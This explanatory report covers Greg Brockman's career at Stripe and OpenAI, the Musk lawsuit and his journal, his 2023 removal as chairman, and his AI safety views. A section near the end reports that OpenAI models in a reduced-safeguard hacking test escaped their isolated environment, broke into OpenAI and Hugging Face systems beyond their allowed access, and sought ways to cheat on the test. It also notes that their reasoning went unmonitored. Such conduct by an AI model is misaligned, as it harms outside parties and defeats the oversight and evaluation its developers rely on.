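# Greg Brockman at OpenAI: his roles, his removal as chairman in 2023, his views on AI safety and his political donations

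## Who is Greg Brockman, and what did he do in building OpenAI?

Greg Brockman (born 29 November 1987) is an American software engineer who co-founded OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, in 2015. He was its first chief technology officer (CTO), later chaired its board, and has been its president since 2022. The board removed him as chairman in November 2023, on the day it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Brockman returned within a week, and by August 2026 he ran most of the company's operations outside research. In the spring of 2026 he and Altman were defendants in a lawsuit by their co-founder Elon Musk, and the trial made Brockman's private journal and the size of his fortune public.

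### Stripe and the founding of OpenAI

Brockman grew up in North Dakota, where he took university mathematics courses while still at school. He learned to program after high school so that he could put a chemistry textbook on a website. He had written a hundred pages of it but, without a PhD, had little hope of finding a publisher. He went to Harvard, switched to MIT, and dropped out in 2010 to join Stripe, a start-up that the brothers Patrick and John Collison had founded to make online card payments simple for programmers.

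In his blog post *#define CTO*, Brockman described designing Stripe's servers and its store for credit card numbers, then gradually taking on recruiting, company culture and T-shirts. Stripe made him CTO in 2013, a title he said only named the job he already did. He was unsure what to do with it. After hiring a manager for the engineers, he asked about twenty CTOs how they spent their time, found only one who acted as chief architect, and went back to writing code. By his own count, he helped Stripe grow from 4 to 250 employees. He left in May 2015.

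As Brockman was leaving Stripe, Patrick Collison sent him to see Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Brockman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, that Collison was half hoping Altman would talk him into staying. Three minutes into the conversation, Brockman and Altman found they both wanted to do something in AI. Brockman had been discussing AI's long-term risks in a weekly reading group at Stripe.

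The project took shape over a dinner in August 2015 with Musk, Altman, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and a few others. On his blog, Brockman credited Musk and Altman with the vision of a safe AI project for humanity's benefit. He and Altman worked to assemble a team. They still lacked a technical visionary, and Sutskever, who came from Google, became research director. In its first months, OpenAI worked out of Brockman's apartment in San Francisco.

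OpenAI announced its founding as a nonprofit on 11 December 2015. The founders wanted to advance AI for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (announcement quoted in Fortune, 2015). Brockman told Stratechery that the nonprofit form was Altman's idea. OpenAI has since described its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. In a 2019 blog post, Brockman and Sutskever defined it more commercially, as automated systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work".

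A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its board of directors is responsible for the charity's purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit board would later control a very large business. Money was short from the start. The founders announced that donors had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI (2025) said in a court motion that it received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020. Musk gave $38 million in the first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Brockman promised to give $100,000 but never did.

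### His titles and his work up to November 2023

The founding announcement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, listed Brockman as CTO and Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Musk left the board in February 2018, and Altman became chief executive in 2019. By December 2020 Brockman was also chairman, and Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020) introduced him as "chairman and CTO". On 5 May 2022 OpenAI (2022) announced that he was becoming president, a new role that combined his coding with company strategy, and said he was then training its flagship AI systems. He was both president and chairman until 17 November 2023.

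Brockman started at OpenAI as an engineer, not an AI researcher. He wrote on his blog that he spent the company's first three years dreaming of becoming a machine learning expert but made little progress, and that it then took him another nine months of study and practice to become one. He worked on Gym, a toolkit of practice environments in which researchers test programs that learn by trial and error, and on the interface through which outside developers pay to use OpenAI's models. He also helped train large models, including Codex, which writes computer code.

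His best-known early project was OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2. Nobody could program a good strategy by hand, so five neural networks learned by playing the equivalent of 180 years of games against themselves every day. In April 2019 the system beat the reigning world champions at an event where Brockman was master of ceremonies.

The founders also learned from Dota how much computing they would need. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that every experiment on even the simplest, one-against-one version of the game already used more than a thousand processor cores. The following month he wanted to increase the number of graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, from 600 to 5,000. Brockman drew the same lesson, and in January 2018 he emailed Musk that OpenAI had to build its own AI hardware, a massive data centre and the best software team in the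 next three years. Much of his later career follows from that list, and by November 2025 Fortune (2025) was describing him as central to the company's programme of chips and data centres.

His account of the ChatGPT launch is mostly about infrastructure as well. GPT-4, the model he and his colleagues thought would change the world, finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI held it back for about six months. In late November the company released ChatGPT with the older GPT-3.5, which Brockman regarded as a way to test the servers before GPT-4's release. He had little reason to expect a hit, since OpenAI had been paying some 200 testers to use it. Demand then broke every system the company had, and for a while the bottleneck was the login page. Brockman presented GPT-4 in a live video demonstration on 14 March 2023.

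### The quarrel with Musk, and how a charity came to control a company

OpenAI's need for computing meant it needed more money. In July 2017 Sutskever guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. The estimate was encouraging, but OpenAI had no hope of raising that much in donations. The emails from that summer come from a selection that OpenAI (2024) published while Musk was suing it. OpenAI chose which emails to show, but many of the words are Musk's own. On 13 July Brockman reported after a meeting that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Eight days later Brockman emailed Musk a three-stage path in which OpenAI would stay a nonprofit through the end of 2017, become a for-profit with its own hardware in 2018, and become a government project at some unknown date.

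On 11 August OpenAI's program beat top professionals at one-on-one Dota, and Musk called it "the triggering event" for the next step. About six weeks of negotiations followed. By OpenAI's account, Musk asked for a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. In an email of 13 September he wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people, and that he would be content to end up with a quarter of the influence. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

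Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted the proposed structure, but on 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman, for himself and Brockman, to explain why they could not. He wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that since OpenAI existed to prevent an AI dictatorship, it made no sense to build a company that would let one man become dictator if he chose. Musk replied within ten minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying with the nonprofit, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who paid for their start-up. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

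The talks, then, broke down over control, and Musk did not oppose a for-profit OpenAI in 2017. Altman returned to the issue of control in court in 2026, recalling that when the founders discussed succession, Musk had replied with words to the effect of "maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Musk next proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, and the others refused. In January 2018 he told them they were on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and that to keep it they must try their best "to remain a non-profit". Musk resigned from the board the next month.

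OpenAI decided that same year to create a for-profit subsidiary, and announced it in March 2019 as OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board governed the company and could dismiss its executives. As Altman later reminded Musk in a text message, the board could also cancel everyone's equity if safety required it. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI has since reorganised again. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, now runs the business. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation and owns a large block of its shares.

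### The journal

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024. A donor who dislikes what a charity later does with the money generally has no remedy except to stop giving. The law professor Sam Brunson told Fortune (2026) that the exception is fraud, where the donor has to show that somebody lied to him when he gave. Musk's lawyers therefore needed evidence of what the other founders privately intended in 2017, and they obtained Brockman's journal in the exchange of documents before trial.

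Its most famous line, from September 2017, is "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) quoted it from the January 2026 order in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial. Before it, Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In a longer extract that Tom's Hardware printed, he also wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick.

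How this question reflects on Brockman depends on when in September he wrote it. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, a trial report for the legal news service Law360, placed it days after Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, which would look bad. But until 20 September all the founders, including Musk, were openly negotiating over shares in a for-profit, and Brockman might reasonably have asked what his would be worth. The remark about Musk's terms suggests that he was bargaining in this way, though it does not prove it. In any case, he and Sutskever admitted something similar in their email to Musk on 20 September, saying that they had been wrong to let "the idea of financial return" drive their decisions.

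The entries about the nonprofit come from 6 November 2017, when Musk was pressing for the Tesla merger. After breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. Later in the notes he wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Of Musk, he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out." He expected a nasty fight, after which Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". He also thought it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

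Musk's side read all this as a confession. His lawyer Marc Toberoff spoke of "knowingly false assurances" in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Another Musk lawyer, Steven Molo, used the journal there to argue that Brockman and Altman had in effect looted the charity. Molo asked Brockman several times whether he was morally bankrupt, and Brockman said he didn't think so. According to The Verge's *OpenAI’s president does ‘all the things,’ except answer a question*, a typical answer from Brockman was "That sounds like something I wrote. Can I see it in context?"

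OpenAI had already given its version of the context in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a post that accuses Musk of cherry-picking and prints longer extracts. According to the company, Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever in October 2017 to "commit" to the nonprofit, and his terms were two more board seats for himself, a promise not to quit for some time, and a ban on poaching staff. On this reading, Brockman was giving himself a reason to refuse a promise he might not keep. The line about stealing the nonprofit comes from a discussion of whether to vote Musk off the board, which they decided against. Brockman gave the same explanation on the stand, as Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom for The Verge.

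The context helps Brockman with the sentence about a lie, because he was not planning to deceive anyone when he wrote that a statement would be false and that he therefore couldn't make it. It helps him much less with the word "correctly", which he used when predicting that Musk would have a fair complaint about their honesty. OpenAI's answer is that Musk and his staff knew of their preference for a for-profit, but that is hard to reconcile with what Brockman wrote that day. Fortune also reported that he and Altman assured Musk at a meeting on 6 November that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. OpenAI maintains that they agreed only to try raising money as a nonprofit for a while, and that by mid-January Musk was backing a sale of digital coins that would also have needed a for-profit subsidiary. Musk had dropped the idea by the end of the month. Tom's Hardware pointed out that OpenAI's post doesn't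 address the $1 billion question.

### His stake in OpenAI, and the verdict

Brockman testified on 4 May 2026 that his share of OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion. Newsday (2026) reported that he had invested no money of his own. He received the stake when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Molo asked why, if $1 billion had been the goal, he had not given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. Brockman answered that he and his colleagues had put "blood, sweat, and tears" into the company in the years after Musk left, and that his own finances still came second to the mission.

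According to WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, he also testified that the foundation's holding was worth more than $150 billion, about five times his own, although donors had given the nonprofit less than $150 million. WIRED put the foundation's share of the company at 27 percent. At the $852 billion valuation that AP used, that share would be worth about $230 billion, so his figure was probably cautious. The charity has certainly gained from the for-profit, but that doesn't settle whether Brockman should have gained so much too.

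Brockman's other financial interests came out under questioning. OpenAI first paid him partly through a $10 million stake in Altman's family office, the firm that manages Altman's private wealth. Musk did not learn of this until 2017, when he asked Brockman and Altman. The stake bears on Brockman's independence because he later sat on the board that was supposed to supervise Altman. Brockman had also invested in at least three companies that signed major deals with OpenAI: the chipmaker Cerebras, the data-centre operator CoreWeave and the fusion start-up Helion Energy. He and Musk were already discussing a merger between OpenAI and Cerebras in July 2017.

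On 18 May, after three weeks of trial and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding and dismissed his claims. OpenAI had argued that the law allowed Musk three years at most, and that he had known the essentials since March 2019, when Altman sent him a draft announcement of the for-profit arm. Musk first sued in 2024.

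Because the case was decided on a deadline, the jurors did not have to resolve its main questions. The largest was whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, a binding duty to use the money for the purpose he gave it for. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the whole case would hinge on this question, and Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring because she considered the question "a toss-up", as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The jurors also did not have to decide whether Brockman misled Musk in November 2017 or whether Brockman acquired his $30 billion fairly.

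## Why was he removed as chairman in 2023, and how did he regain authority?

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, it also removed Brockman as chairman, without explaining his removal in its announcement. The reasons that came out later concern how he treated colleagues, especially Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The evidence for them is much thinner than the evidence against Altman. Brockman did not become chairman again, but within three years he had more control over the company's daily business than he ever had as chairman.

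### How four directors could act without the chairman

The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had six directors that November. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, by then chief scientist, worked at the company. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, from a security research centre at Georgetown University.

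OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without a formal meeting or warning. Four of the six directors were therefore enough to remove Brockman, even though he was chairman.

Altman's opponents had only recently gained a majority on the board. The board had nine members earlier in 2023, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. It shrank when the investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, counted five directors on Altman's side on the larger board, of whom only Altman and Brockman remained after three left.

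Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025, for Musk's lawsuit, that for at least a year he had considered proposing Altman's removal. He said it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

### Five days in November

Around noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, the four directors told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him. They left Brockman out of the call. Within half an hour, Sutskever invited Brockman to a second call, where he learned that Altman had been dismissed and that he himself had lost his seat on the board.

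OpenAI (2023) then announced that Murati would be interim chief executive. In its only sentence about Brockman, it said he "will be stepping down as chairman of the board" and would keep his job, reporting to the chief executive. This made the change sound voluntary and left out that he was no longer a director, which readers had to work out from the list of the four remaining directors.

Brockman would have worked for Murati had he stayed, but he resigned a few hours later, telling staff that "based on today's news, I quit" (Fortune, 2023). He added that he still believed in the mission of building safe AGI. In another post, he wrote that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened by what the board did today" (Fortune, 2023). Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, also resigned.

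By Saturday the directors were already discussing whether to bring Altman back. They also spoke to the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea, and that it quickly failed because of practical obstacles. On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati, who had complained to the directors about both of them, now wanted to rehire them. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as chief executive.

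On Monday 20 November Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at his company. The same day 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The threat was believable because Microsoft was ready to employ the two founders. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever publicly apologised for his part in the dismissals. He testified that he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way".

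The two sides reached a deal on 21 November, and by the next day both men were back, but neither regained his seat on the board. Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of the software company Salesforce, replaced Brockman as chairman, and the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo joined him on an initial board of three. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 along with three new directors, but Brockman did not.

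After the return, Altman wrote to the staff that "Greg and I are partners in running this company," and added that the two had never worked out how to show this on the organisation chart. Murati had already complained that Brockman's place in the hierarchy was unclear.

### The case against Altman and the complaints about Brockman

The board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Much of the support for this came from a 52-page memo that Sutskever had sent to the three outside directors in a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. Musk's lawyer read from the memo during Sutskever's deposition. On the first page, Sutskever accuses Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another.

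The journalist Keach Hagey gave more detail in *The Optimist* (2025), her book about Altman, which the Wall Street Journal excerpted. According to thezvi's summary of the extract, Altman claimed that an internal safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4 when it had approved only one. He had not told the directors that he personally owned OpenAI's investment fund. He also told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley had never said.

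Witnesses at the 2026 trial broadly supported this account. Toner testified by video that the decision began when Sutskever confided in her, and that they used the phrase "a pattern of behavior" (Fortune, 2026). Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, Bloomberg reported. In the reported testimony, both described Altman's conduct, and neither accused Brockman of misleading the board.

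Hagey reported two complaints about Brockman himself. Sutskever gave the board a document about alleged bullying. Murati, to whom Brockman reported, told the directors that he went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed, and that his relationship with Altman made it impossible for her to do her job. The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, another summary of the extract, gives Murati's complaint as the reason the board removed Brockman.

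The arrangement was difficult for Murati because Brockman reported to her, she reported to Altman, and Altman answered to a board that Brockman chaired. The terms the board offered on 17 November would have dealt with this problem, because Brockman would have lost the chair and reported to Murati, who would have answered only to the board. The directors did not need his seat to keep their majority, since without Altman they would have outvoted him four to one. Murati's complaint therefore probably explains much of his removal, although the announcement did not mention it.

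Sutskever confirmed under oath in his deposition that he had written a memo critical of Brockman, similar to the one on Altman, and had sent it to the board. The description of the memo as being about bullying comes from Hagey, and Sutskever did not say under oath what incidents it contained. His lawyers had a copy but Musk's lawyers did not, and the two sides ended the day arguing over whether anybody had asked for it.

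In April 2026, the New Yorker reported that Sutskever's memos contained roughly 70 pages on Altman and Brockman, compiled from Slack messages, personnel records and other internal material, according to a summary in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. If that total includes the 52 pages on Altman, the memo on Brockman is fewer than twenty pages long. The Decoder wrongly described both memos as being about Altman.

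In his deposition, Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in the Altman memo came from Murati, and that he had not spoken to several of the people it named. The memo included a claim that Brockman had been "essentially fired" from Stripe, which Sutskever had heard from Murati. He never asked Brockman about it because, he said, "It didn't occur to me." Brockman says he left by choice. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". If he prepared the Brockman memo in the same way, the two complaints may not be independent, because both could come largely from Murati.

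Hagey made Murati's complaint public. Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to Hagey for the Journal article and did not know who had. thezvi presumed, without inside knowledge, that Murati was a source. Murati's sworn testimony about Altman makes her account of Brockman more plausible but does not confirm it.

Fortune (2024) also reported that Murati was still having to handle complaints about Brockman's leadership style in 2024, well after the board that removed him had gone. The Altman memo records an older dispute, in which Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever sided with Brockman. He thought Amodei's conditions were unfair and blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. It is therefore hard to attribute all the friction around Brockman to Murati, though a power struggle over research is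 not evidence of bullying.

People still disagree about how much concerns about AI safety contributed to Altman's dismissal. The Decoder considers them central, while thezvi argues that the board fired Altman for ordinary dishonesty and that his allies invented the story of a coup by safety advocates. The claim about the safety board's approvals fits both readings because it concerns both lying and safety. Neither of the known complaints about Brockman involves neglecting safety.

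### The review, and Brockman's explanation

The new board asked Taylor and Summers to oversee a review, and they hired two lawyers from WilmerHale, who interviewed Sutskever among others. The review ended in March 2024 and found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed his dismissal to a breakdown of trust with the old board rather than to worries about product safety. At the same time, OpenAI announced that Altman and Brockman would continue to lead the company.

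This helped Brockman's position, but the finding was about Altman and reveals little about the complaints against Brockman. It was also narrow, because conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring it. OpenAI released no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one, according to the New Yorker. Altman recalled that the new directors received the details orally, but a person involved disputed that. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the lawyers looked into the memo on Brockman or what they made of it.

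Sutskever also criticised the process, although he had helped start it. He testified that it "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced.

Speaking to Stratechery in September 2026, Brockman blamed "interpersonal tensions that had built up" and that "we had not sufficiently gotten ahead of". He said things get rougher when people avoid the hard conversation. He saw no direct link to the sudden success of ChatGPT, though he thought everyone at OpenAI felt how high the stakes were. He also conceded that a couple of years earlier the company had "a lot of management debt", meaning management problems it had put off solving.

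Brockman's explanation fits the complaints well. If a chief technology officer cannot manage a subordinate because he is close to her boss, that is an interpersonal tension somebody should have dealt with. But Brockman spoke of "we" throughout, and did not say which tensions involved him or whether he had behaved badly.

### The leave of 2024

In August 2024, nine months after his return, Brockman went on leave. He said he would be away until the end of the year and that it was his first time to relax since co-founding OpenAI nine years earlier. *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported that two other senior figures left at the same time. One was co-founder John Schulman, who went to Anthropic. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI co-founders step back as Schulman leaves for rival Anthropic* reported that only two members of the founding team remained.

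The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported the next month that employees had repeatedly asked Altman to rein Brockman in, and that the two men had agreed Brockman should take time off. This doesn't contradict Brockman's account, because he could have needed a rest while his colleagues also wanted a break from him. When Stratechery asked whether the leave was connected to the events of 2023, he discussed those events but didn't address the leave.

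Brockman came back in November 2024, earlier than planned, to a role centred on large technical problems. By then Sutskever and Murati had resigned, and each went on to start an AI company. Of the four directors who had voted him off the board, only D'Angelo was still on it.

### From data centres to most of the company

Brockman first gained new authority over computing, the subject he had pressed on Musk in 2018. According to Techyes, by August 2025 he was overseeing OpenAI's "scaling efforts like Stargate", its programme of giant data centres, and reporting directly to Altman. That October he and Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, announced a deal for hundreds of thousands of AMD chips, which would draw about six gigawatts, roughly three times what the Hoover Dam can generate. AMD's shares rose 24 percent on the day of the announcement. Su told Fortune that Brockman's insistence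 on thinking big had been essential to the deal.

Brockman took over Fidji Simo's product work at OpenAI, including a planned "super app", in April 2026, when she began a medical leave that she expected to last several weeks, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as health issues force key executives to step back*. Simo, formerly chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, had joined OpenAI in 2025 to run its products and business. On 9 July she said that she would not return full-time and would become a part-time adviser, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026).

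OpenAI divided Fidji Simo's duties among Brockman, finance chief Sarah Friar and strategy chief Jason Kwon. eWeek's *Fidji Simo Leaves Full-Time OpenAI Role*, citing the Wall Street Journal, said that Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, would now report to Brockman. Dresser had also been covering for Brad Lightcap, who stepped down as chief operating officer in April. In mid-August Dresser announced that she was leaving too, less than a year into the job. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) described Brockman as consolidating operating responsibility around himself.

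That month The Verge's *It’s Greg Brockman’s OpenAI now* called him the one person who had "quietly amassed power" through a turbulent year. In The Verge's podcast *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*, reporter Hayden Field said Brockman was in charge of product strategy, consumer and business products (including ChatGPT and Codex), infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth. Field did not list research. Altman, still chief executive, was focusing on long-term plans and the company's expected stock market listing.

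Field did not think Brockman had planned this. Executives changed jobs and then left, often within months, and their work passed to whoever remained. She also thought that resigning in support of Altman in 2023 had earned Brockman a trust that few others had. The closeness to Altman that Murati complained of probably helped Brockman gain power later. That complaint had less basis in 2026, because Brockman ran the product side himself and did not need to bypass the person in charge.

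Many people had left since April, including Bill Peebles, who ran the video generator Sora; Kevin Weil, who led the science division; Kate Rouch, the marketing chief; and Srinivas Narayanan, the technology chief for business products. Forlini (2026) reported in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* that Lightcap left in August to "start something new". On the safety side, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed the departures of Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, who had earlier led work on mission alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams.

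One anonymous source told Axios that people saw the departures as a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. That description cannot fit everyone, since Simo and Rouch stepped back because of their health. Field's industry sources said that companies often change executives before going public, but that losing so many so quickly was unusual.

In a CNBC interview that month, Brockman responded that OpenAI is "a very resilient organization" that has had different leaders in different eras. "I'm constant, Sam is a constant," he said. Field thought he said this mostly because he had to, and she expected the constant reorganisation to unsettle employees, though she agreed that losing Brockman or Altman would matter most. Brockman told Stratechery that the right team for one phase of a company is sometimes the wrong one for the next. That may explain the exit of Lightcap, who had been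 there for years, but it is less convincing for Dresser and Bakalar, who had each been in the job for less than a year.

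## What has he said about AI safety, and what did OpenAI do?

Brockman has thought since before OpenAI was founded that advanced AI could go badly wrong, and he has always concluded that people who worry about this should build it and put it to use. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Brockman then had to defend his position while OpenAI paused some of its training and, a few weeks later, launched the first model it had rated a critical cybersecurity risk.

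### From a reading group to iterative deployment

Brockman's weekly reading group at Stripe discussed thought experiments about AI that people had published online. "It was more philosophy at the time," he told Stratechery. He decided that the best use of his career would be to help AI go "slightly better than it would without me", and in September 2026 he still gave much the same reason for OpenAI to exist. This reasoning holds only if AI is coming anyway, and if one more company developing it doesn't make the others less careful.

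In June 2018, shortly before Brockman testified to Congress, VentureBeat (2018) asked him what should be in place before anyone builds AI systems that behave unpredictably. He called this "the crux of it" and said the technology could be "the most positive thing we've ever created". He also said the field was "in a bit of a fog" that would last until it stopped changing so quickly.

VentureBeat quoted Brockman on another occasion as saying that developers have to ask, "How can this go wrong?" OpenAI had at first withheld three of the four versions of its language model GPT-2, along with the training data and code. It then released the larger versions step by step. This was an early case of what the company calls iterative deployment, releasing successive models and learning about their risks from real use. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, called him "a very vocal proponent" of deciding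 from evidence instead of theories about the future.

The policy doesn't settle how much evidence of danger should delay a release. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, raised this question in March 2025, after the company published an account of its safety thinking that he considered revisionist. Fortune (2025) quoted his complaint that OpenAI seemed to want "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it would act, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". Brundage objected to putting the burden of proof on people worried about the risks. He did not object to gradual release, and he defended the way OpenAI had handled GPT-2.

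Brockman has acknowledged that good engineering won't be enough. Goldman Sachs quoted him as saying "Doing it right is going to be hard" about future systems that could do the work of whole organisations. He thought it would take broader international cooperation.

### The reply to Jan Leike

Jan Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control future AI systems more capable than people. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he said that safety, culture and processes at the company had taken a back seat to "shiny products", Fortune (2024) reported.

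Brockman and Altman answered Jan Leike in a joint post. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, they committed OpenAI to a "very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step" and "world-class security". They also promised to cooperate with governments and do more safety research aimed at different timescales.

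Leike had complained about OpenAI's priorities, and a list of commitments isn't enough to show whether he was right. Most of the commitments are also hard for outsiders to check. The exception is security, which failed publicly at OpenAI two years later.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment in which the company was testing their hacking skills with reduced safeguards. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they looked for ways to cheat on the test. No human had told them to do this.

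OpenAI published its findings in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model most responsible was a research model the company never intended to release. One team had noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious those signs were. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training, but it did not do so in these tests. It estimated that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

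These findings suggest a weakness in iterative deployment. A company learns from releases about the models its customers use, but no customers were using this model. OpenAI had put its best safeguards on its public products and weaker ones on its internal tests.

They also raised the question of whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy, first published in December 2023, that sets danger thresholds for its models and the safeguards each one requires. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the company might already have crossed its own red lines. Critics had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the disputed safeguards were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods. That would be harder to argue about the July models,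 which kept working for days.

Brockman spoke about the incident at a press roundtable in New York that week. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that he called it "indicative of just the moment that we're in". He suggested that models had become good at so many things that it was easy to lose track of how good they were at any one. He said OpenAI was taking the matter "very seriously" and examining every part of its process. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that he also hoped the incident could "bring together the industry".

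Some observers suspected that OpenAI had staged the incident to advertise its models. Forlini found no evidence of this, and news reports described the company's safety teams as alarmed. But OpenAI ended its first statement about the incident by inviting companies to apply for its cyber-defence programme.

In *The Defender’s Window*, a post on his blog on 16 August, Brockman wrote, "We underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models." This was more direct than his July comments on the state of the field, because he was describing a mistake by his own company.

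### The defender's window

In 2026, Brockman told Stratechery that human judgement, oversight and control are critical to maintain, "and to maintain forever". For the same reason, he is careful about whether OpenAI describes AI as a tool or a person, and he thinks people must stay accountable for whatever their company's systems do.

Human control, in Brockman's sense, can consist of good checks and somebody who answers for the outcome, without a person having to read everything. When OpenAI used a model to help design its Jalapeño chip, the engineers spent the last month before a deadline collecting more of the model's improvements rather than working to understand the ones they had. Brockman thought this was fine because they had designed the process so that they could verify the results. This standard is practical, but it depends on the checks working, and they failed in July.

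OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had resigned in support of Altman and Brockman in 2023, sounded more worried. In a September essay, he compared modern AI to an alien life form. "We cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default," he wrote, as quoted by Fortune (2026), and he expected the risks to grow. Comparing AI to an alien is much less reassuring than calling it a tool, though he and Brockman could still agree on every safeguard.

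Brockman also wants many people to have powerful AI. He told Stratechery it was very important that hacking capabilities were not "locked up forever in a small number of labs", because OpenAI's mission includes distributing power broadly. He and Sutskever used a similar argument against Musk in 2017, when they refused to let one man control AGI. In July, when reporters asked about a possible US ban on Chinese models, Brockman said that "having more models is a good thing", but he did not oppose the ban.

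Brockman accepts that wide access also helps attackers, but he argues that the leading companies have the strongest models first and can give them to defenders before attackers get anything similar. He calls this interval the defender's window, during which organisations are supposed to use AI to find and repair the flaws in their systems. OpenAI had begun in February to offer its cybersecurity capabilities to vetted defenders through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

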